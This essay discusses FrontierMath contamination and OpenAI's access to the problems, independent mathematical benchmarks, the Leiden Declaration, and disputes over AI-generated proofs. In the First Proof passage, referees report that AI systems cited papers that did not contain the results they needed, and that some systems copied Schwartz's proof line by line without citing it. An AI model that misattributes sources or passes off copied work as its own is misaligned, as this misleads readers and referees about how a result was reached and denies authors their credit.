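On Tier 4 the numbers are small enough to need an exact calculation. The model solved 18 of the 48 problems. If access made no difference, those 18 successes fell at random across the 48, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them landed among the 20 held-out problems is

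$$\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{28}{18-k}}{\binom{48}{18}}.$$

The average would be 7.5, and the model got 11. The probability of 11 or more is 3.5%, and the probability of a result at least as unlikely in the other direction, four or fewer, is 3.3%. The total is 6.8%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The model also did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, which is the opposite of what cheating would be expected to produce.

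The two gaps almost cancel out. If access made no difference, one would expect 34 of the solved problems to be held out (26.5 in Tiers 1–3 and 7.5 in Tier 4). The actual number was 33.

This is good evidence against wholesale memorization, which was never very likely because the model failed on 135 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It's much weaker evidence against a small leak. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage, and two dozen memorized answers would raise the score by only 10 points.

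The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard. They may not be, because Epoch AI was still finalizing the held-out problems for the base set in January 2025, after the original benchmark had come out. If models from Google or Anthropic also scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems, the gap would probably be due to harder problems rather than OpenAI's access. Epoch AI's post doesn't give those scores.

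Romer's objection applies to the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, whose statements OpenAI can read, but not to the 20 in Tier 4, which are better protected. Even those could be exposed during testing, because Epoch AI has to send the questions to the model, usually through the developer's servers. Commenters on Meemi's post disagreed about whether a company would search its logs for them.

### Why the comparison cannot detect selection

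None of this is much evidence about whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between versions of its models. Suppose the company has two versions and keeps the one that scores higher on the 237 problems it can grade. If that version really is better at hard problems with checkable answers, it will also do better on the held-out problems, and the gap between the two scores will stay the same.

Choosing the version of a model that scores best inflates its score only to the extent that the version was lucky. If twenty versions of equal ability each solved about half the problems, luck with those particular problems would raise the best one's score above its true ability by about 6 points at most. That would be too small to detect on its own on Tiers 1–3, where a gap has to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual threshold.

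People read a FrontierMath score as a sign of general mathematical ability. Selection of this kind can make it a less reliable sign, even though the model really can solve the problems, because a developer that uses FrontierMath to guide its work may improve most at questions in the same format, with a definite answer and no proof. The held-out problems share that format, so they can't be used to tell how far the ability extends beyond it. The developer also has an advantage over competitors who can't use the benchmark this way.

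### Errors in the answer key

Another weakness of the GPT-5.4 Pro comparison is that it predates the June 2026 revision, in which Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. According to its changelog, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

A model can be marked wrong for reasoning correctly about a faulty problem. This happened on one of the public samples, where several models correctly answered the question as printed, but the question contained a mistake and the expected answer was different. If most of the errors had this effect, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only around 60% on the old version. Errors spread unevenly between the held-out problems and the others could also create or hide a gap in scores.

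The errors in the answer key offer a way to check for memorization. A model that has memorized the key will sometimes give the key's wrong answers, which nobody would reach by sound reasoning. A pattern of such answers on the problems OpenAI could read would be much stronger evidence of memorization than a 10-point gap. Epoch AI's announcement of the revision does not mention such a check.

That announcement, in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. The errors had evidently made every company's models look weaker than they were, without favoring any company much. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's access is exclusive, so a model can evidently rank first without its developer having the solutions.

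### The scores in late 2026

OpenAI retook the lead in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on the corrected Tier 4 of 97.6% for that model, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so the top two scores match 40 and 36 correct answers.

Memorization can no longer be the main explanation for a score that high. Epoch AI held out 20 Tier 4 problems before the revision and removed only 7 from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the held-out problems should remain. A model that missed only one problem must have solved nearly all of them. GPT-6 Astra has also produced mathematics that had no answer key. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

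The access terms have changed less than the scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI still stated that OpenAI had exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. OpenAI can therefore still use those problems to compare versions of its models, although a test on which its best model misses one question in 41 is of little further use. Epoch AI has turned to unsolved questions for newer models. Its *AI in math* lists a September 2026 benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were unsolved in August.

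## Tests and rules set by mathematicians

Harris had already published his own benchmark when he complained in August 2025 about benchmarks built for the industry. "My benchmark, first two questions" appeared in *Silicon Reckoner* that April, and the full list followed in July. The problems had a deadline in 2026. In a footnote to the August essay, Harris said he had been thinking about a few of them himself. He thought it unlikely that anyone would solve one before the deadline, but promised to replace any that were solved.

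Harris was evidently asking questions whose answers he didn't know. Unlike FrontierMath, a list of such questions doesn't have to be kept secret, but a specialist has to read every proposed solution, and a model's failure means little if every human has failed too. In *Knowledge Collapse*, a long June 2026 essay in Boston Review, he discussed other people's benchmarks without mentioning his own.

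### Three larger tests

Bigger groups have since tried to set tests that are both independent and practical. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) collected research-level questions with known answers. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* consists of questions that nobody had answered.

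| | First Proof, second batch | Benchmarks in Leipzig | Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10, each needing a written proof | 100 with known answers | 50, with answers a program can check |
| Who chose them | The organizers, from problems that researchers offered | The 49 mathematicians who compiled them | Epoch AI, with an editorial board of mathematicians |
| Who paid | Foundations, OpenAI and Anthropic | A Max Planck institute hosted; an outside company supplied the large-scale model runs | Schmidt Sciences, plus sales of the checking programs |
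| Who had the answers before the test | Contributors, organizers and referees | The mathematicians involved | Nobody |
| Outcome | At least one system solved 7 | 1 still unsolved in September 2026 | AI has solved some, mostly with human direction |

First Proof began in February 2026 as an experiment with no funding and no formal grading, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The organizers published ten questions from their own research, gave everyone a week to solve them and then released their own proofs. OpenAI seemed to have solved five and Google DeepMind six. But some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the companies' mathematicians had helped. Andrew Blumberg, one of the organizers, told Harris that people tend to believe a working mathematician's proof is an honest attempt, because mathematicians have reputations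 to protect. Machines, which have no reputations to protect, "can produce an endless succession of wrong proofs".

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by university teams, that call publicly available models. Specialists reviewed the solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one. Everyone who contributed a problem had to promise not to work for an AI company from March to September.

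The referees found things that a FrontierMath score can't show. The systems often worked through routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest one, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the result they needed. One system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees, but no system made real progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth.

The most revealing problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide to make a smooth Möbius band that doesn't pass through itself. For First Proof he restated the problem using flat triangles, so that nobody could just quote the theorem, and wrote in advance that a correct solution unlike his would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by translating his published proof. Several solutions borrowed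 his wording, in places line by line, and his labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human who submitted such a solution would face a plagiarism complaint.

The Leipzig questions are closer to FrontierMath's format. A single attempt by each of five leading models and their predecessors left 41 unsolved, and twenty attempts by each of three models reduced that to 16. This second drop partly reflects persistence, because one correct answer in any run is enough to take a question off the unsolved list. A model with only a 5% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right at least once in twenty attempts with probability

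$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The organizers could identify the successful run because they had the answer, whereas a mathematician with a new question would have twenty answers and no answer key to check them against. The third stage is more impressive because two models that reason for longer had only three attempts each and left just 2 questions unsolved.

Epoch AI tries to keep questions that nobody cares about out of *Open Problems*. It removed one problem because no solution would have been publishable on its own, and another because it was not notable enough in hindsight. A fixed list also provides what Epoch AI calls a "denominator". Companies announce the problems their models solve, but without a fixed list it is hard to tell how many comparable problems the models can't solve. However, the site stopped displaying failed attempts in June 2026, so visitors can see that a problem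 is still open but not how often models have failed at it.

The main limitation is that a program must be able to check the answer. Dan Romik, a member of the editorial board, explains in Epoch AI's commentary that this favors counterexamples over general theorems. A disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, would qualify for the list, but a proof would not.

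### Whether these tests meet Harris's objection

Harris wants questions to matter to mathematics whether or not a company has any use for them. First Proof meets that standard best, since its problems arose in research that people were doing anyway. *Open Problems* mostly meets it too. The Leipzig questions are less clearly interesting in themselves, because somebody already knew the answers, but no company set their specifications.

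First Proof's funding complicates its independence. The organizers asked for donations from companies whose systems they were considering for the test, so OpenAI helped pay for a test of its own model. The donations pay for creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, but none of the money goes to the editors or directors. The arrangement is still much better than the FrontierMath contract, because the donations came without restrictions and First Proof released the problems, proofs, referee reports and logs to everyone on the same day.

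All three tests still give the industry a target. Thomas Bloom, another member of the editorial board, writes in Epoch AI's commentary that he hopes the collection will steer AI toward questions that mathematicians care about, which goes well beyond measurement. The checking programs that OpenAI bought could also provide feedback for training models, though fifty problems would be very few for that purpose.

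In *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris goes further and distrusts benchmarks in general. He cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and other economists in which too much reliance on AI for context-specific problems eventually destroys human knowledge, and says that every benchmark so far has consisted of such problems. The model's theoretical equilibrium is weak evidence about mathematics, and Harris himself calls a flood of plausible but unchecked papers the more immediate risk. But he is right about what the tests omit. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and admit they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

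### The Leiden Declaration

Harris has also helped write rules. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. Sixteen of them, including Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and Harris, then drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by the end of July.

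It recommends that papers list the automated tools and computing resources behind a result. Authors should look for the earlier work that made an AI-assisted result possible, and say in print if they can't trace it. Credit and responsibility should stay with humans. It also recommends that professional societies insist on peer review and not accept a press release in its place, and that nobody use mathematicians' work as training data without their consent.

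To protect mathematicians' autonomy, the Declaration calls for public research laboratories financially independent of industry and legal help for mathematicians who deal with companies. It asks individuals to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would do, even if results take longer. Karthik Ganapathy, a co-author of the Declaration, explains the worry in UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics* that research questions may gain priority because machines can handle them, at the expense of questions with "deeper intrinsic value".

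The section on companies is milder. Under it, collaborations with industry should meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another, and employees and contributors should be free to speak openly about company policies. Harris wrote that these paragraphs were a compromise. He also reported complete consensus that mathematicians should not take part in developing technology for warfare, oppression, mass surveillance or the undermining of democracy. Under the published wording, which is weaker, mathematicians should evaluate the consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", so each of them decides what counts as harmful.

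The clause on speaking openly would have helped FrontierMath's contributors if they had known there was something to speak about. But the Declaration doesn't require that people who write problems for a company be told who is paying or who will own the results, and many of the contributors complained that they weren't told. It also has no means of enforcement. *Mathematics is not rational, really!* reports that on July 31 no signatory listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation. Harris concluded that the industry was hostile, though some employees may just need permission to sign.

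Mathematicians disagree most seriously about authorship. Tim Gowers and Tom Hales both object to reserving credit for humans and consider an AI the legitimate author of at least one important result. Gowers asks what a human could take credit for if an AI found a problem in the literature, solved it and supplied a computer-checked proof. OpenAI has similarly argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

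Harris replies that an author has to intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. He adds that authorship is a social convention, so people will settle the question politically. That seems right about who gets listed on a paper, but it doesn't resolve Gowers's difficulty, because a rule that only humans get credit could require someone to accept credit for work they didn't do.

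Epoch AI has run into the same difficulty on a small scale. A group solved one of its open problems, a question in Galois theory. One member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded the solution as human. In September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone.

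### Mathematics as a gift

Harris gave his reasons for the Declaration in several places that summer. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, published in Columbia's news pages, he wrote that industry publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding (Harris, 2026). He wanted to affirm that the field "flourishes independently of the imperatives of the commercial AI market".

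*Knowledge Collapse* gives the fuller argument. Harris calls mathematics a gift economy, in which people share proofs, diagrams and definitions freely, and says anything they keep secret doesn't count as mathematics. They do it because they like it, so he considers it a rare surviving example of "unalienated labor".

Harris's example of alienated labor comes from an email his department received in January 2026. A firm called Handshake AI offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model to read and summarize scientific papers. The firm that had commissioned the project would own the results, and Harris presumed that the researchers would never learn its name. He doesn't mention FrontierMath, but contributors to it who didn't know about OpenAI's role were in much the same position.

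The gift economy is a slightly flattering picture, since mathematicians draw salaries and the work they give away brings them jobs and promotion. One could also object that a gift to everyone is a gift to OpenAI as well. But the companies don't give back on the same terms, which gives Harris's side an answer. Simanaitis, in *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 2*, quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, another of the Declaration's authors, who complained that OpenAI had announced a major result without disclosing its methods, prompts, training data or computing costs.

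The result was a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample in May. Victor Wang, one of nine mathematicians whose comments OpenAI published with its announcement, wrote that the "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies deserves further attention". The phrase circulated through a post by Harris and the comments under it. Wang also asked whether three number theorists, whose papers the model had apparently used, had ever imagined an AI turning their work into headline results with large financial consequences.

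In *About that Erdős problem*, Harris (2026) wrote that Wang had come closest to doing what the situation called for, and regretted that the other eight had said almost nothing about the politics of AI. He ended by quoting the policy analyst Amanda Ianthe Greene, who argues that AI was built on everyone's work and that "we should all own it and share in the profits". Her proposal is more radical than anything in the Declaration, and Harris didn't explain how it might happen.

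In *Knowledge Collapse*, Harris points to a more modest alternative in small projects that use AI without a commercial product, including one with Swiss public funding and another that ran a hundred-line program on a laptop. These projects show that independent work is possible, but not that it can match the companies' largest models, which was the difficulty Tao raised.

### Who directs the technology

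The colleague at Fort Collins who compared AI to a bulldozer was right about its power. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, lists the unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the questions that AI helped to settle in 2026.

Harris wrote in June that many mathematicians dreaded a "million-line proof" of the Riemann hypothesis as the defeat of human understanding. The proof that arrived in November had 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within days, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version is still very long, but most of the first proof's length evidently came from how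 it was written rather than from the theorem.

These results make it harder to dismiss the technology, but they don't settle who should choose its uses or what companies owe to the people whose work they build on. The second question came up in September, in a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down, which solved a problem with a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. According to Quanta Magazine, the two had found a proof for the Euler equations of frictionless flow in August.

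OpenAI denied the allegations. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the company said it had not seen the unpublished work and that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI could have heard that a method was working without seeing any of the proof, and in mathematics knowing where to look is very valuable. The prompts are harder to judge because only OpenAI can trace what happened to them, just as only OpenAI could verify its promise not to train on FrontierMath. That is a reason for caution about such tools, not evidence of misuse. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so the dispute is not simply between academics and a company.

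First Proof had already taken precautions against this sort of trouble. Its contributors tested their draft problems only on services that kept no copy of what they typed. The organizers left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of these tests because it wasn't available on those terms. The Declaration calls for companies to get consent before training on mathematicians' work, but it has no specific rule about unpublished ideas that people type into a company's product.

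Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) announced a declaration on mathematics and AI by 25 Fields medalists, including himself. Howlett (2026) reports that the declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. Less than two years earlier, Harris had criticized Tao for writing as if technology advanced by itself.

### The case for adapting

David Bachman, a mathematics professor who also offers consulting on AI, shares most of the values behind the Leiden Declaration but argues that its recommendations mainly protect the existing culture of mathematics (Bachman, 2026, *The Leiden Declaration*). He also argues that attempts to preserve a culture through a massive technological change usually fail.

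His best argument is that human mathematicians will lose credit as AI-generated proofs build on other AI-generated proofs. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier results on which those depend, so human names will disappear from the citations even if every citation is correct. Better attribution by AI companies, which Bachman also wants, can't prevent this. He would put the effort into new forms of recognition, new standards for tenure, and ways to evaluate proofs that are correct but that nobody fully understands. He suggests that faster progress may require giving up some individual credit.

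Bachman's argument works better against the rules on authorship than against Harris's complaint about control, because universities could change how they award tenure and still have no say over which problems companies pursue or what they keep secret. Bachman also isn't a progressive defeatist, since he expects real benefits from the change and isn't just trying to save what he can.

Brune and van Erven favor adapting to AI but share some of Harris's concerns. They adopt Tao's idea that mathematics is moving from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", so explaining results and developing new concepts will matter more than finding proofs. They also insist that humans must remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value. They see the open question as "what kind of mathematics we want to build" with AI, which is close to the question Harris had been waiting for his colleagues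 to ask. They scheduled a workshop for December 4 to discuss the draft.
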